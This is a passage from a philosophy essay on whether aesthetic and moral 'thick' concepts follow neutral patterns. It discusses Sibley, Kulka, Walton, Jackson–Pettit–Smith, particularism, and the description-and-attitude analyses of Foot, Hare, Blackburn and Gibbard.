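Cohen's objection does not defeat the argument about the vase, because we can ask whether being pale, curved and thin guarantees delicacy without first deciding which other words require taste to apply. The objection is stronger against Sibley's claim about aesthetic words in general. Unless there is an independent way to tell which words are aesthetic, he can dismiss any word that neutral conditions guarantee as not really aesthetic.

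### Words that seem to have conditions

Peter Kivy argued that some aesthetic words do have conditions, including "unified" as applied to music. Suppose a composer builds all four movements of a symphony from a single four-note figure. This seems to be a reason for calling the symphony unified, and anyone who can read a score could check it. Sibley could reply that the movements might still sound like four separate pieces. A defender of Kivy might then say that "unified" has two uses, one for what an analyst finds in the score and one for what a listener hears. Sibley says something similar about "delicate", which sometimes means only "thin" or "fragile" when people apply it to glass.

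Kulka thinks that Sibley is right about words of praise but wrong about two other groups of aesthetic words. Words in one group, such as "Gothic" and "tragic", tell us what kind of work something is without praising or condemning it. Someone who has never seen Notre-Dame could work out that it is Gothic from a description of its height, pointed arches and flying buttresses. Kulka also thinks that an account of the plot, scene sequences and close-ups of a 1935 film of *Anna Karenina* would be enough to show that it is dramatic, moving and tragic. But a badly acted film could have the same plot and sequence of shots and make the audience laugh. It would still belong to the genre of tragedy, but it wouldn't be moving. Kulka's case is strongest for words that name styles and genres, and it is doubtful that applying those words requires taste at all.

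Kulka also thinks that there are conditions for applying negative aesthetic words. If a play repeats its first three minutes without change for two hours, we can be reasonably sure that it is boring. Sibley admits in a footnote that a description of a face with one rheumy eye, one missing eye, a wart-covered nose and a greenish pallor may be enough to justify calling it ugly, but he regards such cases as rare. Kulka's own three conditions for kitsch show how easily a list of conditions can include an evaluation. One is that the work doesn't *substantially enrich* our associations with what it depicts, and judging that may take some taste.

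For words of praise, Kulka argues that if neutral conditions were sufficient for exquisite balance, someone could write a manual for producing it, and a manual for masterpieces would be a bestseller. The absence of such a manual shows only that nobody has found the conditions, or that they are too complicated to put in a manual. He also describes a version of the *Mona Lisa* with crossed eyes and a twisted mouth, which matches the original at more than 99 percent of its points but is ruined. This shows that overall similarity is a poor guide to aesthetic quality, but not that no rule determines that quality. A rule determines which numbers are prime, yet changing one digit of a prime number usually produces a number that isn't prime.

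Zemach had made a more modest point against Sibley. People often guess correctly whether a film is delicate or sophisticated from a friend's description of it, so a neutral description could make an aesthetic judgment probable without guaranteeing it. Kulka reads Sibley as denying even this, but Sibley says that the man without taste may frequently be right. He also says that people who hear a description and reply that the thing must be very beautiful usually mean there is only a remote possibility that it isn't. He can accept that neutral features predict aesthetic judgments to some extent, and how well they do so would have to be measured.

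### The history of a work

Kendall Walton argued in *Categories of Art* (1970) that neutral facts about how an object looks or sounds are not enough to settle an aesthetic judgment. He imagined a society that has no paintings but makes works it calls guernicas. Each has the colors and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica*, but its surface sticks out from the wall like a relief map, and the terrain differs from one to the next. Picasso's painting looks violent and dynamic to us, but it would probably look cold and lifeless, or perhaps serene, to people in this society.

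Futility Closet's *Modes of Expression* (2020) reprints a passage in which Walton explains that we take the flatness of paintings for granted and notice their colors and shapes. People who are used to guernicas take the colors and shapes for granted and are struck by the flatness of Picasso's work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Walton thinks a work has the aesthetic qualities it appears to have when people perceive it in the right category, so the two reactions aren't equally correct. Picasso meant to make a painting, and painting was an established practice in his society, so painting is the right category and *Guernica* really is violent and dynamic.

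This widens the neutral base. Someone without taste can look up when an artist lived, what he meant to make and what other artists around him were making. These facts may also explain some of the variation that impressed Sibley. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* describes a large Shetland pony that looks cute if we see it as a horse and lumbering if we see it as a Shetland. Someone who recorded only its size and shape would find the same features paired with opposite judgments, and also recording the category might remove the conflict.

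But the same difficulty arises within each category. The outsider who knows that *Guernica* is a painting still has to find out which paintings are dynamic, and many flat canvases with jagged shapes are not. Besides knowing the category, she has to learn to perceive works in it. Walton says in *Aesthetic Properties* that people learn this through exposure to other works of that kind, which changes what they see or hear without their having to think about it.

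Some categories also involve aesthetic qualities themselves. Walton suggests that lush harmonies are part of what makes music Brahmsian, and that a minuet may need a lilting melody. In the 1970 paper, he also favors categories that make the work better or more interesting when we perceive it in them. An outsider could use the dates and the artist's stated intentions, but she couldn't apply that test. Walton's argument therefore gives her more facts, some of them helpful, but it doesn't show how to get from those facts to an aesthetic judgment.

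### The comparison with morality

Sibley's conclusion is weaker than the shapelessness thesis. He claims that no neutral description guarantees that a thing is delicate, whereas the shapelessness thesis would be that delicate things have no real neutral similarity. Suppose all delicate things, and nothing else, share some complicated relation between thickness, curvature and contrast that nobody has noticed. A person could read a description of a vase that included this relation and still wonder whether the vase was delicate. Sibley would be right that she could accept the description without having to agree that the vase is delicate, but the shapelessness thesis would be false of "delicate".

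He sometimes goes further, saying that the trouble isn't merely extreme complexity and that there is nothing to gain from trying to separate features and generalize about them. Those remarks suggest the stronger claim, but his examples support only the weaker one.

Sibley doesn't extend his conclusion to words for character and conduct either. He says a large enough set of features can settle whether "discourteous" applies, and he groups "courageous" with "lazy" and "intelligent". McDowell's supporters would disagree, and they have a good case. The person who slaps crying babies in order to read shows determination in the face of conflict but no courage. Even "lazy" is less straightforward than Sibley suggests. A man who leaves his work unfinished every day may be ill or protesting against an unfair employer. If he is lazy only when he has no good excuse, the list of defeaters includes an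 evaluation, and "lazy" seems more like aesthetic words such as "delicate".

The argument also applies to analyses that divide the meaning of an aesthetic word into a description and an attitude. *Aesthetic Concepts, Perceptual Learning, and Linguistic Enculturation* (Croom, 2011) describes a common analysis on which calling something delicate expresses a favorable attitude toward things that are small, pale and fragile. An insipid vase may be all three without being delicate, so the description covers too much. A defender could say that the attitude excludes the insipid vase, but then someone who had learned only the description couldn't tell which vases to exclude.

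Sibley agrees that people learn "graceful" from samples, but he denies that they learn any principles from those samples that could guide them in new cases. He explains how a teacher gets a child to notice the grace in a sample, but not why children who learned from different samples later call so many of the same new things graceful.

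## The reply that a learnable concept must follow a natural pattern

Children who learn the word "graceful" from different examples later agree on whether it applies to many things that none of them has seen before, and the same is true of "cruel" and "wrong". In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that this would be impossible if the acts a moral word applies to shared no non-evaluative pattern.

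Their opening example is a broken promise. We hear that a man broke his word and think he did wrong. Then we learn that he had to break it to save a life, and we decide he was right. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and we return to our first judgment. As in Kirchin's chocolate case, each new fact reverses the verdict. McDowell's supporters take such reversals as a sign that no neutral rule could match our judgments. But each reversal in the promise case follows a change in the neutral information, which is what we would expect if our judgments depended on neutral facts.

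### Learning from examples

Jackson, Pettit and Smith say that "right" and "wrong", like "table" and "chair", mark a division between things, so right acts must have something in common that wrong acts lack. López de Sa (2008), in *Defending “Restricted Particularism” from Jackson, Pettit & Smith*, sets out how they argue from this to a pattern that can be described in neutral terms. Supervenience alone would allow right acts to be a random collection in neutral terms, and nobody could learn a random collection from samples. A child hears people call a limited number of acts right or wrong and then applies the words to acts she has never come across, so something must enable her to extend them from the old cases to the new ones.

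They use "pattern" to mean only whatever makes that step possible. The pattern may be enormously complex, perhaps a long series of alternatives joined by "or", and people who follow it may be unable to state it.

A particularist could say that right acts have a pattern that nobody can know. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that an unknowable pattern is no use to a learner, because as far as she can tell the grouping is still random. The particularist could instead say that the pattern is knowable but that only moral words can express it, since right acts share only the fact that they are right. Jackson, Pettit and Smith call this "false advertising", because they think it turns an exciting new thesis about moral principles into G. E. Moore's old doctrine that moral properties are in a class of their own.

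López de Sa is inclined to accept the whole argument, but its last part is weak. An old doctrine can be true, and McDowell's supporters already say that what kind acts have in common is kindness. They need to explain how a child who sees a woman give up her seat on a bus gets from that to seeing that her act was kind.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue for this point from what they regard as a truism, that words apply to things because of how the things are. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu 2012) gives their examples: we ask people who defend abortion why they oppose infanticide, and people who reject contraception as unnatural why they don't object to spectacles. In asking, we assume that anyone who judges two acts differently when they are alike in neutral respects owes us a reason. Jackson, Pettit and Smith find it incredible that people could apply "right" so consistently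 to right acts and no others if those acts were only "a mess" at the neutral level.

### From supervenience to a neutral equivalent

Jackson argues separately, without mentioning learning, that every moral predicate has a neutral equivalent. He starts with a complete neutral description of every possible world, with one act picked out in each. By supervenience, each description settles whether the act is right. Joining all the descriptions on which it is right with "or" gives an infinitely long neutral predicate that applies to all and only the right acts. In *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), Jackson concludes that "right" and this long predicate stand for the same property, since they apply to the same acts in every possible world.

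Philosophers who reject that conclusion, such as Majors, can still accept that the long predicate exists, because its existence follows from supervenience and a generous view of how long a predicate may be. But the predicate would exist even if right acts did not resemble one another. McNaughton and Rawling, who discuss Jackson's view in *Naturalism and Normativity*, draw a comparison with tin openers. Every tin opener is a physical object, but the category of tin openers is of no use in physics. They suggest that the facts that give us reasons to act might be similar, in that each fact is neutral but grouping them together makes no sense from a neutral point of view.

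The comparison also shows that whether someone can see a pattern depends on the choice of neutral vocabulary. Someone who knew only the shapes and materials of tin openers might never see what they have in common, but she would see it at once if she watched people use them.

A list of cases becomes a pattern only if it gives some guidance about cases not on it. Wittgenstein said that games have no common feature, only overlapping resemblances. Chess and tennis both have a winner, tennis and catch both use a ball, and catch and leapfrog both take physical skill. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that even these four games have something in common, since each has a winner, uses a ball or takes physical skill. Tsu defends them against the charge that this is trivial. The list of features gives some guidance about hopscotch, since hopscotch takes physical skill. It would be trivial to say that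 each of the four games is chess, tennis, catch or leapfrog, because that gives no guidance about hopscotch.

It also covers elections, which have winners, and surgery, which takes physical skill. Overlapping resemblances are easy to join with "or", but the result will usually cover too much, and someone who wants a match for "game" still has to find what excludes elections. Tsu remarks that Jackson, Pettit and Smith have not tried to produce such a match.

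### The chocolate case in full

Kirchin's example is small enough to work through if only three neutral features matter: whether an adult withholds the chocolate, whether eating it would put the child's teeth at risk, and whether the child is already upset. The verdicts in rows 4, 5 and 6 of the table come from Kirchin's remarks, and the other verdicts extend his thinking. Suppose a learner hears the verdicts in rows 1 to 5 and has to work out the rest. The last column gives the verdicts of a rule the learner might adopt.

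| Row | Chocolate | Child's teeth | Child's mood | Verdict | "Teeth only" rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | shared | safe | calm | kind | kind |
| 2 | shared | safe | upset | kind | kind |
| 3 | shared | at risk | calm | not kind | not kind |
| 4 | withheld | safe | calm | not kind | not kind |
| 5 | withheld | at risk | calm | kind | kind |
| 6 | shared | at risk | upset | kind | not kind |
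| 7 | withheld | safe | upset | not kind | not kind |
| 8 | withheld | at risk | upset | not kind | kind |

Three yes-or-no features give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 situations. Each can be kind or not kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to classify them all. Each verdict the learner hears halves the number of classifications that fit what she knows. After five verdicts, 8 classifications still fit, one for each way of classifying the remaining three situations.

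"Kind" has a neutral equivalent here, because rows 1, 2, 5 and 6 list the kind acts in neutral terms. But all 256 classifications have an equivalent of this sort, including any that someone picks by tossing a coin. Jackson's argument from supervenience shows only that real moral words have one too.

The verdicts also have a unity, because one sentence covers them. Sharing is kind and withholding is not, unless the child's teeth are at risk and she is calm, in which case withholding is kind and sharing is not. With eight rows, that sentence is hardly shorter than a list of the kind acts. But if the learner also records ten yes-or-no features that make no difference to the verdict, such as whether it is a Tuesday, there are 8,192 rows and the list grows to 4,096 entries, while the sentence stays the same length.

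Even so, the learner may not find that sentence. The first five rows fit all eight remaining classifications equally well, so she has to rely on her own sense of which rules are plausible. If she likes simple rules, she may decide that the child's mood is irrelevant and adopt the "teeth only" rule, on which sharing is kind when the child's teeth are safe and withholding is kind when they are at risk. This rule fits everything she has heard and is simpler than the correct one, but it misclassifies rows 6 and 8. Someone who has often comforted crying children would be less likely to adopt it.

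She would discover her mistake if she heard the verdict in row 6. But outside the example, nobody tells a learner that only three features matter. Twenty yes-or-no features would give more than a million possible situations, and a learner will meet very few of them.

### Why fixed weights fail

A natural way to learn from examples is to give each feature a fixed weight for or against kindness and add up the weights. No set of weights matches the table, because withholding the chocolate would need both a negative and a positive weight. Rows 1 and 4 differ only in whether the adult withholds the chocolate, and withholding it turns a kind act into one that is not kind, so withholding must have a negative weight. Rows 3 and 5 also differ only in whether he withholds it, but there withholding turns an act that is not kind into a kind one, so it must have a positive weight.

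The learner can get round this by also giving weights to combinations of features. For example, she could start every act at 1, subtract 2 if the adult withholds the chocolate, subtract 2 if the child's teeth are at risk and add 2 if the child is upset. She then adds 4 if the adult withholds the chocolate and the child's teeth are at risk, and subtracts 4 if the adult withholds it and the child is upset. She classes an act as kind if its total is above zero. The total for row 5 is 1 − 2 − 2 + 4 = 1, so that act is kind. The total for row 8 is 1 − 2 − 2 + 2 + 4 − 4 = −1, so that act is not. These weights also classify the other six rows correctly.

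A verbal rule with exceptions does the same thing. Sharing is kind unless the child's teeth are at risk, but that exception doesn't apply if she is upset. Withholding is kind only when sharing is not. So one feature can reverse the effect of another without breaking the pattern.

But allowing combinations makes it harder to generalize from examples. Three features form four combinations, so a learner who gives a weight to each feature and each combination, and also chooses a starting number, has eight numbers to adjust. She can then match any of the 256 classifications, so her first five examples give her no basis for classifying the last three, and she is no better off than someone who has only memorized a list. To classify cases she hasn't seen, she has to ignore most combinations, and she needs some idea of which ones to ignore.

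### Particularism

Features that reverse their effect are also the usual starting point for particularism. In *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism*, Väyrynen describes particularism as a family of views. In *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002), a pair of papers, Cullity and Holton examine what its supporters are committed to.

Cullity separates two claims that particularists often make together. The first is that no finite, exceptionless principle leads from neutral conditions to a moral verdict. The second is that the same fact can count for an act in one situation and against it in another. For example, the fact that I would enjoy something is normally a reason to do it, but particularists say that if I would enjoy humiliating someone, my enjoyment is no reason to do it and even counts against it.

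Someone can reject exceptionless principles without accepting that reasons change sides, counting for an act in one case and against it in another. According to Cullity, Roger Crisp and Joseph Raz reject such principles but argue that genuine reasons never change sides. Jackson, Pettit and Smith believe in principles but are willing to accept that reasons can change sides. The chocolate case shows that their position is consistent, because withholding the chocolate counts in favour of an act in some cases and against it in others, yet a single sentence covers every verdict. So particularists cannot refute the pattern theorists just by collecting examples of reasons that change sides.

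Particularists need the stronger claim that the reversals never end. Their argument for it, which Holton calls the supersession argument, repeats the earlier point that however often we revise a neutral principle, some further feature could make an act that fits it bad. Because particularists accept supervenience, they have to allow that an infinite list of possible acts and verdicts would capture morality. Holton therefore takes them to claim that no *finite* set of *finite* principles could yield all the true verdicts and no false ones.

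Cullity's discussion of enjoyment suggests that the exceptions may not be endless. Besides sadistic pleasure, enjoyment gives us no reason to act when people enjoy watching others come to harm without wishing them any, or enjoy destroying things when nobody suffers. The only short way to cover all these cases seems to be to say that enjoyment is a reason when it is innocuous, and "innocuous" is an evaluative word. But Cullity also explains the exceptions with a list of norms that a good person recognizes. Malicious enjoyment conflicts with a norm against harming people, enjoyment of domination with a norm against coercing them, and a vandal's enjoyment with a norm against damaging what is precious. A pattern theorist would welcome a list like this, but an outsider could not yet use it without knowing which things are precious.

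Holton thinks particularists can give principles a role even if no single finite set of them yields every true verdict. Each true verdict might still follow from some set of true principles. After the man has broken his promise, we could state a principle that justifies what he did. But such principles would be little help in deciding what to do next, since we could never be sure which set to start from. On this view, an outsider might understand every explanation the villagers gave her and still be unable to predict their next verdict.

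Holton answers the charge that this would make morality impossible to learn by comparing morality with arithmetic. Kurt Gödel proved that no finite set of axioms yields all the truths of arithmetic and no falsehoods, yet nobody concludes that arithmetic is unlearnable. Holton admits that the comparison needs more work. One difficulty is that Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue from an ability people have, and nobody can recognize every truth of arithmetic. Children learn to add and multiply, and finite rules cover that completely. If knowing how to use "wrong" is like knowing how to add, the comparison supports the pattern theorists. Gödel's result does make it easier to believe that no finite set of principles captures every moral truth, but ordinary moral judgment might also fail to recognize some of the truths left out.

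Particularism also has a cautious version that doesn't conflict with the argument from learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* suggests that this may be the strongest version that can be defended. It holds that some moral principles may be true, but that moral thinking doesn't depend on them, and that a person of good judgment would need them no more than a healthy person needs crutches. Someone who held this view could accept that wrong acts follow a neutral pattern, and even that an outsider might discover it. She would deny only that good judges rely on principles that state the pattern.

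### Whether anyone could learn so complex a pattern

Jay Garfield doubted that the kind of pattern Jackson, Pettit and Smith describe would explain how people learn moral words. Human memory and attention are limited, so a pattern that people can pick up from examples ought to be fairly short and clear, in which case somebody should have stated it by now. Tsu takes up this objection and adds that if people follow a pattern they cannot state, Jackson, Pettit and Smith need to explain how.

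The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* makes a related argument. Brilliant philosophers have spent their careers looking for exact conditions for knowledge, truth and probability without finding any that are widely accepted. One plausible explanation is that no such conditions exist, and the same may be true of moral principles.

Pattern theorists can answer that a pattern may be easy to learn but hard to state. After a few telephone conversations, most people can recognize a friend's voice, even in sentences they have never heard her say. Yet hardly anyone could describe the features that make this possible well enough for a stranger to pick her out. Computer programs trained on labeled examples can also sort new cases by rules that nobody has written down. Past failures to define moral and aesthetic concepts in natural terms are therefore strong evidence against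 short definitions, which Jackson, Pettit and Smith never promised, but only weak evidence against patterns that need long definitions or cannot be stated at all.

This answers Garfield's doubt about whether such learning is possible, but Tsu is right to ask how it works. People can learn voices from so few examples because they hear some differences as important and hardly notice others, rather than considering every possible combination of sounds. A similar explanation for moral words would have to specify which differences between acts strike a learner as important, and whether they would strike an outsider the same way.

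Tsu also argues that concepts may not require a common pattern. In the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's experiments, people identified robins as birds more quickly than they did penguins. On her theory, someone who learns "bird" learns features that typical birds have but some birds lack. Jonathan Dancy used her work to argue against the idea that anyone who can use a concept must have found something common to all its instances.

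The speed of people's answers is poor evidence that the members of a group have nothing in common. In 1983 Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found that people rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, although all odd numbers share an exact common feature. Birds are also a poor example of a group with nothing in common, since penguins and robins both have feathers.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith could even accept that people learn "cruel" from typical cases. A learner might remember a boy tormenting a cat and call a new act cruel if it is similar enough. Cruel acts would then share a sufficient similarity to that case, and if the similarity depended only on neutral features, it would be a neutral pattern. An outsider who knew the typical cases and how to measure similarity to them could apply that pattern. This prototype theory helps particularists only if measuring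 similarity depends on moral judgment.

Tsu bases another objection on John Horty's work on defaults, generalizations that hold unless something defeats them. If you tell me Tweety is a bird, I infer that Tweety flies, and if you add that Tweety is a penguin, I take it back. Tsu thinks knowing how to use "bird" consists in knowing such defaults and when they fail. Since not all birds fly, he doubts that a theory based on common features can explain the inference.

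But inferring that a bird flies is different from telling whether something is a bird. A person can know what birds are usually like and still recognize a penguin as one, and a pattern theorist only has to explain how she recognizes it. Defaults can also be part of a pattern. "Sharing is kind unless the child's teeth are at risk" is a default, and together with its exceptions it settles every row of the chocolate table. If the exceptions to a moral default are finite and neutral, someone can in principle learn them all. If they never end, people's ability to recognize new ones needs explaining as much as their original ability did.

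### What counts as similar

The truism that words apply because of how things are depends on what counts as similar, and so does the shapelessness thesis. Tsu points out that Jackson, Pettit and Smith never say how to measure similarity.

His example is jade. People consistently apply the word to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in chemical composition and structure. The word still follows a neutral pattern, because "jadeite or nephrite" is easy to learn, and carvers valued both stones for much the same toughness and polish. The example shows that things can be a mixed collection by one standard of similarity, such as a chemist's, and a natural group by another.

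Tsu also mentions the invented word "grue", which applies to things that look green if examined up to today and to things that look blue if examined later. Every green thing a child has seen so far is also grue. A learner who found "grue" natural could therefore agree with us about every example so far and disagree tomorrow, like Wittgenstein's pupil who adds 4 after 1000. Children go on using "green" as we do because they share our sense of which things are alike.

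McDowell can use this to explain how people learn moral words. He quotes Stanley Cavell's remark that speakers who understand one another share "routes of interest and feeling", along with a sense of what is humorous, outrageous or "similar to what else". Tsu illustrates the point with a Chinese example of filial piety, in which an elderly man puts on colorful costumes and dances for his even older parents. A foreigner might watch several such performances and see what they have in common, but not why they are acts of piety. He could predict that people will call the next dance pious, but he would find it much harder to predict whether they will say the same of a different kind of act, such as a son hiding his illness from his parents.

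Tsu concludes that Jackson, Pettit and Smith have not shown that there must be a neutral pattern, since a shared form of life could explain people's agreement without one. That seems too quick, because people who share an upbringing are still judging neutral facts, here a dance, a costume and two aged parents. If they reliably give the same verdict on the same facts, then those facts and the upbringing together fix where the word applies. Their agreement is too extensive to be luck, so they are picking up on something. Jackson, Pettit and Smith consider the possibility that only our responses unite right acts, and they accept that this would still be a pattern, although not one in the acts themselves.

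Defenders of this reply define a pattern as whatever lets a learner go on from examples to new cases. But the same examples can lead one learner to the right rule and another to the wrong one, so the defenders face the harder question of which learners the pattern must help. Their evidence shows that children can apply a word correctly to new cases when they grow up among people who use it and come to share those people's sense of which differences matter. Whether an outsider could do the same depends on how far her sense of similarity matches that of the people who use the word.

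In the village, the observer might do quite well. She is human and knows about marriage, jealousy and gossip, so she will notice many of the differences that matter to the villagers. More entries in her notebook will eliminate many wrong rules. But if the villagers care about a difference that seems trivial to her, as the child's mood seems trivial to the learner with the "teeth only" rule, she may settle on a rule that fits all ten years of entries and still be wrong about the widow's lodger.

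## Accounts that split value concepts into description and attitude

The village observer would need only her notebook if some neutral description in it settled whether "chaste" applied. In *Moral Arguments* (1958), Philippa Foot claims that a neutral description does settle whether "rude" applies. She was answering philosophers, including Hare, who held that facts alone never oblige anyone to accept a value judgment. "Rude" counts as a value word by their own tests, because it expresses disapproval and people use it to discourage conduct. But it applies only to behavior that causes offense by indicating lack of respect. Keeping your hat on in someone else's house indicates disrespect by convention, but pushing a man out of your way indicates it without any convention.

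Suppose someone agrees that an act caused offense in this way but denies that it was rude. Foot would ask him what he does count as rude. If he calls it rude to walk slowly up to a front door, but doesn't think this offends anybody, he is no longer talking about rudeness. He might scold slow-walking children, but he couldn't apologize for his own slow walking, because he would have to admit it had offended no one. Foot concludes that the neutral description entails the value judgment. She allows that a man may accept the description and refuse to say "rude" at all, because he rejects the practice of judging manners. But if he agrees to discuss whether an act was rude, he can't dismiss the offense as irrelevant.

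Hare replied in 1963 with a comparison, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. If Foot's reasoning were sound, a man's being German would entail that a contemptuous word for Germans applies to him, and anyone who knew he was German would have to despise him. But people who don't share the contempt just say "German". Hare thought someone could likewise accept Foot's description and refuse to use the word "rude". He admitted that few value words have a neutral equivalent, but a speaker can make one, for example by putting scare quotes around "rude".

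The *Encyclopedia* objects that refusing to apply a word to something doesn't make the word false of it. To block Foot's inference, Hare needed a case in which her description is true and "that was rude" is false. He could say instead that the disapproval belongs only to the word "rude", not to the claim a speaker makes with it. Foot's inference would then be valid, but its conclusion would be a neutral claim expressed in disapproving language.

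It is also doubtful that Foot's description is neutral. Suppose a black passenger in a segregated town sits down beside a white man, who takes offense because he thinks she has shown him no respect. If "lack of respect" means only that she didn't defer to him as local custom required, the description is neutral and true of her, yet most of us would deny that she was rude. We could exclude the case by saying that she didn't owe him that deference, but what people owe one another is a question of value. Foot might answer that etiquette is conventional, so the passenger was rude by the town's standards and right to be. An outsider could learn "rude" in that sense by recording who takes offense at what. But someone who used the word that way would be reporting what the town condemns without condemning anything herself.

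### The simple formula

Hare's two-component analysis doesn't need Foot's entailment. Roberts states the simplest version for "tactful":

*x is tactful if and only if x has neutral feature T, and x is good because of having T.*

*T* stands for whatever specific neutral features the analysis assigns to tactful acts. The analysis needs the word "because" since a nurse's gentle remark might have *T* and yet be good only because it gets the patient to take his pills. Praising the remark as tactful would then praise it for the wrong reason.

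Hare held that consistency requires anyone who judges one act good because it has *T* to judge every other act with *T* good too. A speaker who has once made this judgment is therefore committed to calling every act with *T* tactful. On this view, an outsider can identify those acts just by knowing what *T* is, without using the evaluative second half of the formula.

Roberts points out that someone could keep the formula but give up Hare's requirement, by holding that *T* makes some acts good and not others, depending on the circumstances. Suppose *T* is steering a conversation away from a painful subject. A dinner guest who does this for a recent widow is tactful. A doctor who does it to a patient who needs to hear her diagnosis is not tactful, because he is failing to do his job. An outsider who knows what *T* is can tell that both acts could be tactful, but to tell which one is, she has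 to judge which one *T* makes good.

However, this escape works only if nobody can state when *T* makes an act good. If we could state this in a manageable set of principles, we could add them to *T* to form a longer neutral description, which Roberts calls *T!*. An outsider could then learn *T!* and ignore the evaluation, as she could on Hare's version. Defenders of the revised formula therefore have to agree with particularists that no such principles exist. They keep the split between description and evaluation but give up the neutral rule that made the split attractive to Hare.

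### Attitudes carried by tone

Simon Blackburn thinks there are no thick concepts, only words to which speakers attach attitudes by convention or tone of voice. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka (2009), in *From Thick to Thin*, report his example of "frugal", which is often praise but becomes a complaint when a guest says it of his host's dinner. Davis (2022), in *Thick concepts and reasons for action*, suggests that "extravagant" may work the same way, since extravagance with money worries us but extravagant costumes improve a Christmas pantomime. These reversals don't settle the matter in Blackburn's favor. Kirchin accepts that a thick concept can be used to praise in one case and criticize in another, but he still holds that it is evaluative through and through.

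Blackburn argues that an attitude can affect which things people use a word for, as well as their tone when they say it. He imagines people who despise fatness and say "fat" with a sneer. They may not call the opera singer Luciano Pavarotti "fat", because they admire him too much to sneer at him. The sneering word then applies to fewer people than the ordinary word "fat" does. An outsider could find out who is fat with a set of scales, but to learn the sneering word she would also need to know what these people admire.

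Roberts adds that the outsider in the example would be unable to learn how to apply the word only if nobody could list the grounds for an exemption. If the sneerers spare great opera singers and no one else, "fat and not a great opera singer" closely matches their use of the word, and the outsider could learn to apply it if she had a neutral test for great singers.

Blackburn's bolder reply to McDowell is that an attitude may respond to things that have nothing neutral in common. People laugh at puns, at a pompous man slipping on ice and at a good impression of their boss. According to Blomberg, Blackburn thinks that "funny" is shapeless, and he sees no reason in advance to expect everything that prompts a reaction to share a neutral feature. An outsider with no sense of humor might therefore never learn to predict what people will find funny. But "funny" need not describe a special feature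 that only amused people can detect. People may simply be expressing amusement, and what amuses them may follow no neutral pattern. If so, even a proof that "cruel" is shapeless would not by itself refute non-cognitivism.

McDowell had warned that people who apply a word to a shapeless class and describe nothing may only be sounding off. Blackburn answers that they can still care about consistency. We should worry if we react differently to two cases and can't find any difference between them, but we needn't find something common to every case that gets the same reaction. This standard requires little more than supervenience, which even coin tosses could satisfy. Our sense of humor has more order, since friends often laugh at the same new joke, and Blackburn needs to explain where this order comes from. He can look for an explanation in human psychology, which is also needed to explain how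 children learn the word.

Blackburn doesn't think most value words are like "funny". Blomberg says that Blackburn takes "cruel" and "courageous" to have a neutral shape and expects such words to be common because they are easier to teach. Blomberg sees a further defense here, since a non-cognitivist could grant that people who say "funny" or "gross" are only voicing reactions, but insist that the words we need for serious moral argument all follow neutral features. That would make non-cognitivism depend on an outsider being able, in principle, to learn "cruel", and the examples of the spinal tap and the forgotten neighbor show how hard it is to say what she would be learning.

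Blackburn also has a moral reason for keeping description and attitude apart. *Sensibility Theory and Conservative Complancency* (Ross and Turner 2005) examines it. In his example, a bully teases a shy newcomer at a boarding school. On McDowell's view, a moral judgment is a single state that both describes the situation and motivates a response. Blackburn worries that the bully could then claim that he simply sees that the teasing is fine and dismiss his critics as blind. If description and attitude are separate, we can agree with the bully that the newcomer is frightened and ask what response this deserves.

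Ross and Turner broadly share Blackburn's non-cognitivism, but they think this argument fails. On either theory, critics have to change what the bully cares about, and McDowell agrees that training can change what a person can see. They also stress Blackburn's remark that no "simple chute or conveyor belt" carries us from a description to a response. More general concerns, such as wanting people not to suffer, link noticing that the boy is frightened to condemning the teasing. On this version of the split, an outsider could know the whole neutral description and still not know what response to expect, because she doesn't know the concerns that link the two.

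### Gibbard on "lewd"

Allan Gibbard, another non-cognitivist, names a particular feeling in his analysis of "lewd", which Elstein and Hurka quote. The feeling, which he calls L-censoriousness, is a special kind of shock and censure toward the agent. On his account, to call an act lewd is to say that this feeling is warranted because the agent has gone beyond certain limits on sexual display. The limits are those whose crossing generally warrants this feeling, either on no further grounds or on grounds that apply specially to sexual displays.

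On this analysis, only sexual display can be lewd, so a man who beats his wife or shows off his learning isn't lewd, however shocking his conduct. The analysis mentions limits but doesn't specify them, so two people can share the concept and disagree about whether a dance is lewd. The word "warranted" separates what is lewd from whatever happens to shock people, since a prude may come to think that his own shock is out of place. For Gibbard, someone who calls a feeling warranted expresses acceptance of norms for having it rather than stating a fact.

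The requirement about grounds excludes sexual displays that are objectionable only for an unrelated reason. Suppose a dancer performs beside a busy road and distracts drivers. If people would object in the same way to a juggler, their complaint doesn't show that the dance is lewd.

To predict how insiders use "lewd", an outsider would have to know this specific feeling and when they think it is warranted, not just what they consider wrong. Suppose the villagers disapprove of two displays at a wedding, one because it shocks them and the other because they find it pathetic. An outsider who knew only that they disapproved of both might call both lewd. But it is hard to explain to her which feeling Gibbard means. If he can identify it only as the shock that goes with finding something lewd, he has used the word he set out to explain. She might learn to recognize the feeling from people's faces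 and behavior, but then she would be relying on their reactions as well as on the acts they judge.

### Fixing only the general kind

Elstein and Hurka propose an analysis with a similar structure but without the special feeling. They think many thick concepts specify only a general kind of neutral feature, and evaluation determines which features of that kind count. Their example is "distributively just". A distribution is just if it is good and has certain distributive features that make any distribution with them good. The meaning of the word doesn't specify which features these are.

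If two villagers earned 120 coins from a harvest and one did twice as much of the work, an egalitarian would think that 60 coins each is just. Someone who believes that people should receive what they deserve would think the just division is 80 and 40. On the simple formula, *T* would be equality for the egalitarian and proportion to merit for the other person, so they would mean different things by "just". On Elstein and Hurka's analysis, they have the same concept and disagree about which pattern of shares is good.

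The neutral part of the concept still excludes some uses. The generosity of the man who arranged the division is not a proper reason to call it just, since his generosity isn't a feature of how the shares compare. The border is vague in places. A utilitarian may say that the just division is whichever one produces the most happiness, and Elstein and Hurka think there may be no settled answer to whether he is using the concept or abandoning it.

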